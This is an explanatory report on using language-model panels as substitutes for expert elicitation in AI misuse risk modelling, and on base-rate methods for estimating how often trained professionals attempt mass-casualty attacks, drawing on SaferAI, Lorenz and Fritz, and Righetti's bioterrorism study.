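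## Experiments with language models in place of risk experts

When records can't establish how often an event happens, risk assessors usually ask experts. Some researchers now put the same questions to an "LLM panel". They run one or more language models several times, usually giving each run a different expert role, and combine the estimates. Most of these experiments concern cyberattacks, but they are among the most direct tests of language models on questions that have no outcome to check the answers against.

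### Why risk modellers turned to LLM panels

A risk model breaks a danger into factors and combines their probabilities and sizes into an estimate of expected harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models of cyberattacks from a project led by SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The project aims to estimate uplift, the amount by which AI assistance increases the number of attackers or their chance of success. Most factors therefore need one estimate for attackers without AI and several more for attackers with AI systems of increasing ability.

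Few usable records exist for most of these factors, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The usual substitute is elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. In the Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and give reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months, and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 risk assessment of five US nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years.

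SaferAI had too few experts to provide estimates for all nine of its risk models. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists about its model of ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, with written reasons, then repeated the process after a discussion. That came to about 400 numbers per expert. The nine models together needed thousands of estimates, so the researchers used a language model for the other eight.

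In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, one reader questioned whether a risk model should need so many numbers. The reader argued that experts would do better if the researchers asked them directly for the annual damage, because a fixed chain of factors leaves out effects that could change the total enormously. For example, attacks may multiply once criminals see that a method pays, and companies may spend more on defence once losses mount. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that, on broad ones, each expert tends to picture a different scenario. The reader answered that if experts agree about the parts but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the risk model then hides their disagreement.

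SaferAI hoped to try both approaches and compare them, but it could not get enough of the experts' time. An LLM panel could answer both kinds of question in an afternoon, but when estimates are this easy to get, modellers may be tempted to add more factors than the evidence supports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts worried about this, because a very detailed model built on weak evidence can give a false sense of accuracy.

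### How an LLM panel produces an estimate

Lorenz and Fritz follow the Delphi method closely, but language models play both the experts and the facilitator:

1. The researchers give each panelist a role. Their five cybersecurity roles are a defence specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Every panelist reads the same evidence pack. It defines the quantity, states the assumptions and lists known figures, such as the success rate without AI.
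3. Each panelist writes an estimate, a plausible range and the reasons for them, without seeing the other answers.
4. Another run of the model summarizes the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone. The panelists then confirm or revise their estimates.
5. The researchers combine the final estimates, usually by taking the mean, or the median if a few very large answers could distort the mean.

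Putting the ransomware study's questions to a panel this way took 100 queries and about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, an analyst can afford to rerun the study after removing a piece of evidence, rewording a question or switching to another model.

SaferAI's version is simpler and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five roles. The team tried a second round with feedback, but it did not noticeably improve the estimates, so they kept a single round.

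### Predicting hidden benchmark scores

To test their panels on known quantities, Lorenz and Fritz had them estimate hidden success rates of AI systems on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. Cybench has results for 20 systems on 40 exercises, and CyberGym has results for 23 systems on 1,507 software flaws. BountyBench has results for 10 systems, with separate success rates for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. For each hidden rate, five panelists saw the remaining rates and a short description of each system. They answered only once, so this test does not cover the feedback round.

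| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, average error in percentage points | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, average error in percentage points | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Guessing the mean of the other systems, average error in percentage points | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.1, correlation with the true rates | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, correlation with the true rates | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

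Both panels were far better than the simple guess and were well calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points. Two models that anyone can download, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. Llama 4 Maverick, the only model tested that does no extended reasoning, was off by 10.8 points on Cybench.

The BountyBench correlations overstate how good the panels were. The systems found at most 12.5% of the flaws but repaired between 25% and 90% of them, so a panelist who knows only that finding flaws is harder than repairing them will get a high correlation. When Lorenz and Fritz compared systems within each type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

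Memorized scores are unlikely to explain much of the result. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after both models' training data ended, but an early version of Cybench came out before then. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without any other information. The average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, several times the errors in the main test. The panels also stayed fairly accurate on systems whose results appeared after the training data ended.

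The panels relied on the identity of the AI systems they were judging. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with the names of the systems and the benchmark removed, leaving only numbers. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench, from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym, and from 0.71 to 0.30 within the task types of BountyBench.

Guesswork would produce a negative correlation here if panelists guess near the average of the scores they can see. Suppose three systems score 10%, 20% and 60%. If the researcher hides the 10% score, the other two average 40%, so a panelist would guess about 40%. If the researcher hides the 60% score, the panelist would guess about 15%.

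Naming the AI systems restored most of the panels' accuracy, whereas describing the benchmark without naming them barely helped. Without the names, one panelist estimated the missing score at 32.5% because the other scores rose in steps of 2.5 to 5 points. With the names, the same panelist ranked GPT-4o below Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had scored 60%, and above o3-mini, which had scored 22.5%, and estimated about 30%. Lorenz and Fritz count the improvement in the panels' favour, but it also means that much of the accuracy came from general knowledge about well-known AI systems.

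The panelists' ranges were much less reliable than their estimates. The true rate fell between their lowest and highest plausible values in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. But a risk model needs a measure of uncertainty for every factor, and an analyst who entered these ranges as 90% intervals would make the final result look more certain than it is.

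### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then gave LLM panels the same questions that human experts had answered in three earlier studies. The first was a SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The experts saw five Cybench exercises of increasing difficulty and assumed for each that it was the hardest one the model could solve. They knew that the chance of success without AI was 25%.

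The two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. All four gave higher estimates for AI models that could solve harder exercises.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Every panel started from the same 25%, so it makes sense that their estimates for the easiest exercise all fell between about 27% and 34%. For the hardest, they ranged from 38% to 82%. The headline comparison also leaves out the second human panel. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from the first panel, and the second panel was 16.6 points from the first, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from the second. Opus 4.1 mostly gave higher estimates than the first panel, and the second panel gave lower ones, so Opus 4.1 and the second panel were probably almost 30 points apart.

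It is also unknown which human panel was right. They differed by 16.6 points, so at least one must have been wrong by 8.3 points or more on average. GPT-5.1 could agree closely with one panel because it shares that panel's errors.

Three models have answered the questions that SaferAI put to its nine experts in the ransomware study. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. (Fritz co-wrote both papers, and the roles on his panels are adapted from SaferAI's.) The models' probabilities were close to the experts'. Murray and colleagues report that Sonnet's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never off by more than 15%.

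The models disagreed with the experts and with one another on counts. The table shows median answers for attackers with an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the two medians, which is only a rough guide to what a full risk model would produce.

| | Without AI (given) | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
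| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

By this calculation, Opus 4.1's estimates imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. The panels' written reasons don't explain the difference. In the final round, every panelist on both panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but the GPT-5.1 panel estimated that these would still allow about 3 times as many attackers, and the Opus panel about 18 times as many. Lorenz and Fritz had another model label 1,862 explanations from humans and models by the kinds of reasoning they contained. Adding these labels to the question and the panel explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right.

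The third study compared LLM panels with 22 specialists who had estimated in 2019 how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For 2050 under strong warming, both panels gave a median of about 65 mm, against 120 mm for the specialists. Lorenz and Fritz describe the panels as tracking the experts over shorter periods, which is fair in millimetres but less so as a ratio, since the panels' 2050 median was only about half the experts'. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still around half the experts', while Opus 4.1's was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. The 2019 study is older than the models and may have been in their training data, so even the agreement is hard to interpret.

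Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1 newer measurements showing that, in the few years after 2018, the ice sheets had added less than half a millimetre to sea level beyond the earlier trend. The panel's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under strong warming, the median dropped from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. It is plausible to lower the estimates in response, but a few years of measurements are weak evidence about a date almost three centuries away, and a fall of one-fifth may be an overreaction. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right.

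### How SaferAI's estimates grew with AI capability

In SaferAI's study, Sonnet's estimates of counts and damage were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. These differences compound because a risk model multiplies the estimates together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the experts' figure, or about 37 times lower. In the full ransomware model, the increase in risk from AI was much smaller with Sonnet's estimates than with the experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

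The gap widened as the assumed AI system became more capable. The experts' estimate of total risk rose steadily with each harder task, while Sonnet's rose less and sometimes fell. A fall makes no sense, because the prompt specified that the AI system could solve the task in question and all the easier ones, and a more capable assistant should not make an attacker less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues suggest some explanations. Sonnet's estimates may have depended on how relevant a task was to the attack instead of how difficult it was. The ranking of the tasks by difficulty may also be wrong, since one of the two benchmarks has no good measure of difficulty and the researchers ranked its tasks partly by asking a language model. The experts saw all the tasks together, which would have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers. The panels in Lorenz and Fritz's study could also see their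 own earlier answers, and in the pilot questions their estimates rose with every task.

As the assumed AI system became more capable, the experts also became less certain and left more room for very large losses. That is reasonable, since nobody has yet seen what attackers would do with such a system. Sonnet's uncertainty showed no clear pattern and was lowest for the AI capabilities of the time. This may be a more serious weakness than the lower average, because risk managers care most about the largest possible losses.

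SaferAI suspects that its model-based totals are too low, but in the other study Opus 4.1 gave much higher counts than the same experts did. No single correction, such as raising every LLM estimate, would fit both. The two studies used different prompts and procedures as well as different models, so it is not clear how much of the contrast is due to the models.

The experts are themselves an imperfect standard. They were a convenience sample, and they disagreed most about counts, especially at high levels of AI capability. One gave a figure three times lower than the stated baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every capability level. Some experts with outlying answers gave suitably wide ranges, but others were as confident as the rest of the group.

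SaferAI also had one cybersecurity expert check all of the estimator's uplift values for implausible ones. This can catch absurd numbers, but a reviewer who has already seen a figure may find it easier to accept than to replace. *LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation* (Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) describes separate validation experiments by SaferAI, in which the model's estimates again resembled those of the more conservative human experts. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, credit Quarks and colleagues with showing that such estimates can be internally coherent and move in plausible directions, but add that nobody has yet shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. The falling risk estimates in the ransomware model suggest that even their coherence is unreliable.

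Eight of the nine risk models had no human panel for comparison. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One disagreement in the ransomware study came from the wording of a question. The panels had to estimate the average ransom. According to the evidence pack, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The researchers wanted the average among victims who pay, but their wording seemed to ask for the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. That average would be 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

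The human experts all used the intended meaning. In each LLM panel, four of the five panelists started from $165,000, so their estimates were far below the experts'. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the intended meaning and asked the question again, every panelist's first estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000. The models had followed the original wording more literally than the humans did, so their low estimates were not necessarily a result of bad reasoning.

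The feedback round made the original problem worse. One Opus panelist had interpreted the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the summary described this as notably higher than the other estimates, the panelist cut it to $275,000 to be closer to the group. A GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its estimate and explained that the others seemed to be mixing up two quantities. The Delphi method is supposed to spread good arguments through a panel, but the Opus panelist moved toward the majority without being given any argument that its estimate was wrong.

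Such an error can also be easy to miss. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning that the models produce before they answer. The Opus panelists' written explanations did not mention the $165,000. The researchers looked for a cause only because their human panel had given different answers.

### Five roles on one model

A Delphi panel is useful because its members know different things and make different mistakes. Giving one language model five roles produces much less variety. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4 points.

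Another test replaced the five simulated cybersecurity specialists with five copies of a generic superforecaster and repeated the pilot questions. The combined estimates changed by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1, far less than the 16.6-point difference between the two human panels. GPT-5.1 draws on the same training whether it is simulating a compliance officer or a malware analyst.

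The roles are more noticeable in the explanations than in the numbers, which barely differ. GPT-5.1 panelists referred to their supposed job or background in 19% of their explanations and Opus panelists in 10%, while the human experts never did. This can make a transcript read like a debate among specialists.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose all panelists are equally accurate and the correlation between any two panelists' errors is *ρ*. The mean of *k* panelists is then as reliable as the mean of this many independent ones:

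effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation *ρ* between panelists' errors is 0.8, a panel of five is worth about 1.2 independent panelists, and a panel of 100 is worth less than 1.3. If *ρ* is 0.3, a panel of five is worth about 2.3. These correlations are made up, since nobody can measure errors on questions with no known answer, but they show how quickly the benefit of extra panelists shrinks when they share mistakes. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI used fewer than the 50 roles in earlier research to save time and money. It probably lost little by doing so.

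Jackson and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model an expert role improved its answers. This is compatible with the results above, because a role can lead the model to use relevant facts without making its errors independent of the other panelists' errors.

Assessors should therefore be careful with final agreement, the usual sign of a successful Delphi study. After feedback, the Opus panelists' answers converged much more than the human experts' did, and nearly all LLM explanations in the second round mentioned the group's average or the feedback. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models. Using several models is the better way to add variety, although models trained on much the same text will still share some errors.

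### From benchmark scores to human intent

The models did well on the hidden-score test, but that task is very different from estimating how often professionals defect. The panelists saw the results of many similar AI systems on the same tasks and had to place one more system among them. There is no comparable table of defection rates for chemists, nurses and pilots from which to estimate the rate for laboratory scientists. The panels also did well because they knew the AI systems by name, and an invented scientist is more like one of the unnamed systems.

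The test also covered much larger probabilities than the 0.5% that the model gave for the professional. Cybench and BountyBench have 40 tasks each, so the smallest possible success rate above zero is 2.5%. An average error of five points is small for a success rate of 40%, but it is ten times as large as 0.5%.

Murray and colleagues argue that language models only have to match human experts to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper. This is persuasive for some questions. If an evidence pack supplies a baseline and the question asks for a probability near it, an LLM panel will probably give about the same answer as a human one. An assessor who would have accepted the experts' answer can save months of work by using the LLM panel. But matching the experts does not show that the models are accurate, and there are no data on real attacks to check either panel against.

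Defection also resembles the quantity on which the two LLM panels agreed least, the number of attackers. Both depend on people's motives, opportunities and fear of punishment, whereas the chance that an attack step succeeds is mostly a technical question about tools and defences. The panels estimated 27 and 175 attackers, although both had started from a given baseline of 10. An assessor who asked them about defection would have no reliable baseline to give them.

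## Estimating the chance that a professional defects to misuse

An assessor can build a rough baseline for defection without a language model by counting the known cases in some group and dividing by the number of person-years observed. Known cases are few, so the result will be imprecise, but it can still rule out some of the answers a model might give.

### Choosing what to count

The assessor first has to define defection by specifying the population, the period and the amount of effort that counts as an attempt, because the estimate depends heavily on all three. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, estimates how often lone individuals try to cause an epidemic. Many people might tell a survey that a pandemic would be good, and some might press a button to start one, but far fewer would take real steps of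 their own accord. Righetti counts only people who put at least a month of serious effort into an attempt in a given year. For people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, the estimate is 0.3 per million per year.

The table combines this rate with Righetti's other assumptions, for example that only 8% of people who put in a month would keep going for a year.

| What the assessor counts | Result |
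|---|---|
| One person spends at least a month on an attempt this year | 0.3 in a million |
| One person spends at least a year on it | 0.024 in a million |
| One person makes an attempt and manages to release a virus | 0.04 in a million |
| One person's attempt causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths | 0.008 in a million |
| One person makes an attempt at some point in a forty-year career | 12 in a million |
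| At least one of 150,000 such people makes an attempt this year | 4.4% |

All six figures follow from the same assumptions, but the largest is more than five million times the smallest. A model asked for "the chance that a biologist defects" could reasonably take that to mean any of these questions.

The estimate also depends on which kinds of harm count. Righetti's definition covers only attempts to cause an epidemic, so it leaves out attacks that use a poison or a disease that does not spread from person to person. An assessor who includes those attacks is estimating a broader event, which must be at least as common.

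AI assistance further complicates the definition because it can change how many people try, how many succeed, and who has the necessary skills. Righetti considers a future AI system that coaches people through laboratory work and planning. In this scenario, the share of science graduates who could produce a virus rises from 1% to 11%, while the share of biologists with doctorates rises only from 20% to 40%, since many of them could already do it. Righetti also doubles the rate at which science graduates try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million per year, because better odds of success may tempt more people, but keeps the rate for biologists with doctorates at 0.3. An assessor who asks about defection "with AI" should therefore say whether newly capable amateurs count as professionals. If they do, the group becomes much larger and its average member less likely to try.

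### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the best-known case of a suspected laboratory insider, someone mailed anthrax spores to three media offices and two US senators in the autumn of 2001. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). After seven years, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked for the US Army, had sent the letters. He died in an apparent suicide in July 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* reports that the authorities would probably have charged him with using a weapon of mass destruction, but no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and said that Ivins had acted alone.

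A committee of the National Research Council then reviewed the science behind the investigation and found that the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Its vice chair, David Relman, said in KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) that the evidence supported a link between the letters and a particular flask but did not prove it. The Justice Department replied that investigators had gotten a critical lead from the science and that it still held Ivins responsible. The committee's finding doesn't clear him, since its task was to review only the science.

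The letters count as one case of an insider attack if the assessor accepts the FBI's conclusion, but not if the sender lacked legitimate access. An assessor could reasonably count the case and then check how much the estimate depends on it.

The estimated rate depends on which years the assessor counts. Many people study laboratory insiders because of the anthrax letters, so any period chosen with the letters in mind is certain to contain a case. One case in the ten years around 2001 gives a rate five times as high as one case in fifty years. The assessor can avoid this bias by choosing the period for some other reason, such as when reliable records begin.

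### Rates in other groups

Other kinds of violence have left more cases to count. The rates in this table come from Righetti's appendix, converted to a common unit.

| Group and act | Known cases | Rate per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pilots: murder-suicide using an aircraft, 1970–2024 | 6 | 0.33 |
| US adults: mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 845 | 0.08 |
| People with science degrees: pursuit of biological agents, 1993–2024 | 6 or 7 | 0.01 |
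| US adults: plots to assassinate the president since 1945 | 32 | 0.0025 |

Pilots are the closest match to laboratory scientists. They also undergo long training and screening, and their ordinary work gives them the means to kill many people. But crashing an aircraft takes minutes, while Righetti's definition requires at least a month of effort, which leaves time for the scientist to reconsider or for colleagues to notice. Righetti expects attempts to cause an epidemic to be more than ten times rarer than attacks by pilots. The pilot rate is probably too low, because the calculation applies a recent count of 333,000 pilots to every year since 1970, although there were fewer pilots in earlier years.

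Companies and governments also keep records of insider threats, meaning harm by people with authorized access. Typical cases are theft, fraud, leaks and sabotage. Like embezzlement, these are too different from mass violence for anyone to estimate its rate from them. The records are more useful for learning which warning signs employers tend to miss.

Public records also omit attempts that failed early. US state and local police do not have to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Public sources list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin since 2000, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, which is over 30 times as many. Nobody has published the cases behind that opinion, so it is hard to check, but it shows how much an assessor's estimate could change depending on the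 allowance for hidden attempts.

Rates also change over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and half of them involved people inspired by a group but not connected to it. If people copy one another, a long-run average can be a poor guide to next year. Screening also affects the recorded rate. If employers turn away some dangerous applicants, the rate covers only people who passed the checks, so it would be too low for a workplace with weaker checks.

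### A worked estimate

In this invented example, 10,000 people in a country work with hazardous materials. Over 30 years, there is one recorded case of a member of this group deliberately causing serious harm. The assessor wants to estimate the rate per person per year and the chance of a case next year.

1. The record covers 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 person-years.
2. One case in 300,000 person-years is a rate of about 3 per million per year.
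3. Chance alone could produce one case when the expected number was as low as 0.025 or as high as 5.6. These are the limits of a 95% interval. Dividing both by 300,000 gives a range from about 0.08 to 19 per million per year.
4. At the central rate, the expected number of cases among 10,000 people next year is 0.033. The chance of at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.033</sup>, or about 3%. At the two ends of the interval, it is about 0.1% and 17%.

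The upper end of the interval is more than 200 times the lower end, so this estimate is poor by ordinary standards. But it is still good enough to identify answers that are far too high. If a model put the chance of defection at 1 in 1,000 per year, for example, that would mean ten cases a year in this workforce, or 300 over the whole period. The table shows the same comparison for both readings of the 0.5% from the original question.

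| Model's answer | Expected cases over 30 years | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% per year | 1,500 | 1 |
| 0.1% per year | 300 | 1 |
| 0.5% over a forty-year career | 38 | 1 |

For the 0.1% answer to be right, 299 of 300 cases must have gone unrecorded. That is very hard to believe if a case means somebody caused serious harm, but easier to believe if it means somebody spent a month planning and then gave up.

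If the record misses as many attempts as ricin specialists believe, the assessor can allow for the hidden cases by raising the estimates thirtyfold. The central estimate becomes about 100 per million per year and the upper end about 560, which is still below 1 in 1,000. A 0.5% chance over a career is about 125 per million per year, close to the adjusted central estimate. So the record is strong evidence against a 0.5% yearly rate of harm, but it doesn't rule out a 0.5% chance that a professional makes some kind of attempt during a career.

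If the one recorded case turns out to be the work of an outsider, the count and the lower limit both fall to zero, and the upper limit falls from 19 to about 12 per million per year. An assessor worried mainly about underestimating the danger would reach much the same conclusion either way.

The interval accounts for chance variation in a small sample but not for other sources of error, such as hidden cases, changes in screening and a badly chosen period, so the true uncertainty is greater.

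### How much a worrying description can add

The estimate applies to an average member of the workforce, but a prompt often describes a particular person. If the scientist in the prompt has debts and a grudge against the employer, a higher number makes sense, though Bayes' rule limits how much higher it can be.

A base rate of 3.3 per million per year rises to 0.5% only if the description is about 1,500 times as common among defectors as among other staff. Even if every defector fits the description, no more than 1 in 1,500 other staff can fit it. Grudges are far more common than that. If 10% of ordinary staff have one, learning of a grudge can raise the probability at most tenfold, to 33 per million. Two facts that are each true of 10% of ordinary staff, and independent among them, can raise it at most a hundredfold, to about 330 per million, or 0.03%.

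This limit assumes that the baseline is right. If the baseline is instead 19 per million, the top of the interval, the description would need to be about 270 times as common among defectors as among non-defectors. Some evidence is that strong, such as a credible report that the scientist has threatened to attack people. But many details that make a scenario memorable, such as a divorce, a missed promotion or strange working hours, are too common among innocent people to change the estimate much.

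The assessor can therefore also ask the model how many defectors would fit the description and how many other staff would. The model may get these numbers wrong too, but the assessor can ask an employer or run a survey to check what share of staff have a grudge or heavy debts.

### What could distort a model's answer

There is evidence from other kinds of question that models make errors by writing round numbers, moving their estimates towards figures in the prompt, and sometimes hedging towards 50%. Hedging raises a forecast that is near zero. Rounding a forecast of 3 in a million up to 0.1% multiplies it by more than 300.

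Little is written about scientists who never defect, which may also raise a model's estimate, though this is conjecture. A model that judged frequency by how often it had read about something would greatly overestimate defection. But accounts of attacks by scientists often mention that such attacks are rare, and a capable model may take that into account.

A vivid prompt could have a similar effect. People often judge a detailed story more likely because it is easier to imagine, and models that learned from human writing may do the same. An assessor can test for this by asking for the probability that a scientist defects and then, in a new conversation, the probability that a scientist loses a promotion, falls into debt and defects. The second probability should not be higher unless the prompt presents the extra details as known facts.

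The effect of safety training is even harder to guess. Developers train models to be careful with questions about misuse, which could push an estimate too high, as a warning, or too low, to avoid casting suspicion on a profession. The training could also make the model refuse on some runs, in which case the average covers only the runs that produced a number. Developers sometimes give researchers versions of their models with certain safeguards removed, which can be compared directly with the standard versions. A difference would show that the training affects the answer, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

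Control questions would help separate these effects. The assessor could ask, in the same format, how often pilots deliberately crash aircraft and how often laboratory staff do something rare but harmless, such as leaving to become professional musicians. If the model overestimates both, it probably has trouble with small probabilities in general. If it overestimates only the violent act, news coverage or safety training is a more likely cause. The model may have memorized the number of pilot attacks, so an obscure act with a known rate would make a better test.

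People give some implausible answers too. In a survey that Righetti used, two respondents' answers implied that 1 in 1,000 people in a group would spend at least a month trying to create an epidemic weapon in 2026. Among 150,000 biologists with doctorates, that would be 150 people. Righetti thought some respondents had misread the question.

### How Righetti estimates intent

Righetti's model is one of the most detailed public attempts to put a number on defection by people with dangerous skills. It multiplies six factors:

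expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

*A* is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. *L* is the share who could produce a virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of that group who could also carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped. The report's summary tables label *O* as the share who would be caught, but the calculation treats it as a success rate. *R* is the share who try in a given year, *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four separately for biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. The result is a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

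*R*, which Righetti calls the radicalization rate, is the closest of the six to a defection rate and among the least certain. Its 90% range for biologists with doctorates is 0.03 to 3 per million per year. Righetti names *R* and the size of the largest epidemics as the two main sources of uncertainty in the result. Government agencies with access to secret records might narrow the range, but Righetti doesn't expect much progress from public research.

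The estimate combines counts of past violence, a survey, and a calculation based on extreme beliefs. For the calculation, Righetti guesses how many Americans hold views that might justify an epidemic, how many of them would act violently, and how many of those would use a disease. The median result is one attempt for every 2.1 billion person-years. This rate is probably too low, as Righetti acknowledges, because some attackers have no clear ideology.

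The appendix correctly calculates that 32 assassination plots since 1945 amount to about 1 per 400 million adults per year, but the main text gives the figure as 32 per 400 million and uses it as a guide to how often people attempt to cause an epidemic. The final estimates also differ about thirtyfold. The appendix gives 1 in a billion per person per year, while the main model uses 1 in 33 million for science graduates. Because the model multiplies its factors, lowering the radicalization rate thirtyfold for every group would reduce the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.005%.

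The rate for biologists with doctorates is ten times the rate for science graduates, a multiple based largely on judgment. Righetti argues that experts may be more likely to try because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, and mentions Ivins as an example. Both reasons are plausible, but the resulting rate of 0.3 per million is almost the same as the rate of murder-suicide among pilots, which doesn't require months of preparation.

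Another check on the model is to add up the attempts it implies. Multiplying each group's size by its rate gives about 0.05 attempts a year by biologists with doctorates, 0.6 by science graduates and 2 by everyone else, or more than 80 attempts worldwide between 1993 and 2024. The database that Righetti used lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents in those years, even though it also covers agents that could never cause an epidemic. The rates would be right only if most attempts went unrecorded, which is possible because one month's work can count as an attempt.

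Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, then made their own estimates. Their median for the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with the AI coach, while Righetti's figures were 0.15% and about 1%. (The web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion.) The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's numbers, which makes the agreement less reassuring. In the earlier survey, where nobody had seen those numbers, the typical estimate for experts was about 1 in 100,000 per year, more than 30 times Righetti's. Some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

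### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The survey that Righetti drew on was part of the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. For its main question, experts estimated the chance of an epidemic in 2028 directly, rather than through the separate factors. In one scenario, AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. In another, AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus. The median was 1.25% in that scenario, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen orders and customers.

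Most of the experts expected the first of these conditions, AI matching the top team, to be met only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 met it by April 2025. Someone who accepted the conditional forecast would then have raised their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, after o3 had passed the test. Their median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the new question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. The participants were different from those in the earlier survey, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. They may have thought that a good test score is weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory.

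If so, the forecasters were still too optimistic about AI's usefulness. Parry and colleagues asked them to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and some with language models as well. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

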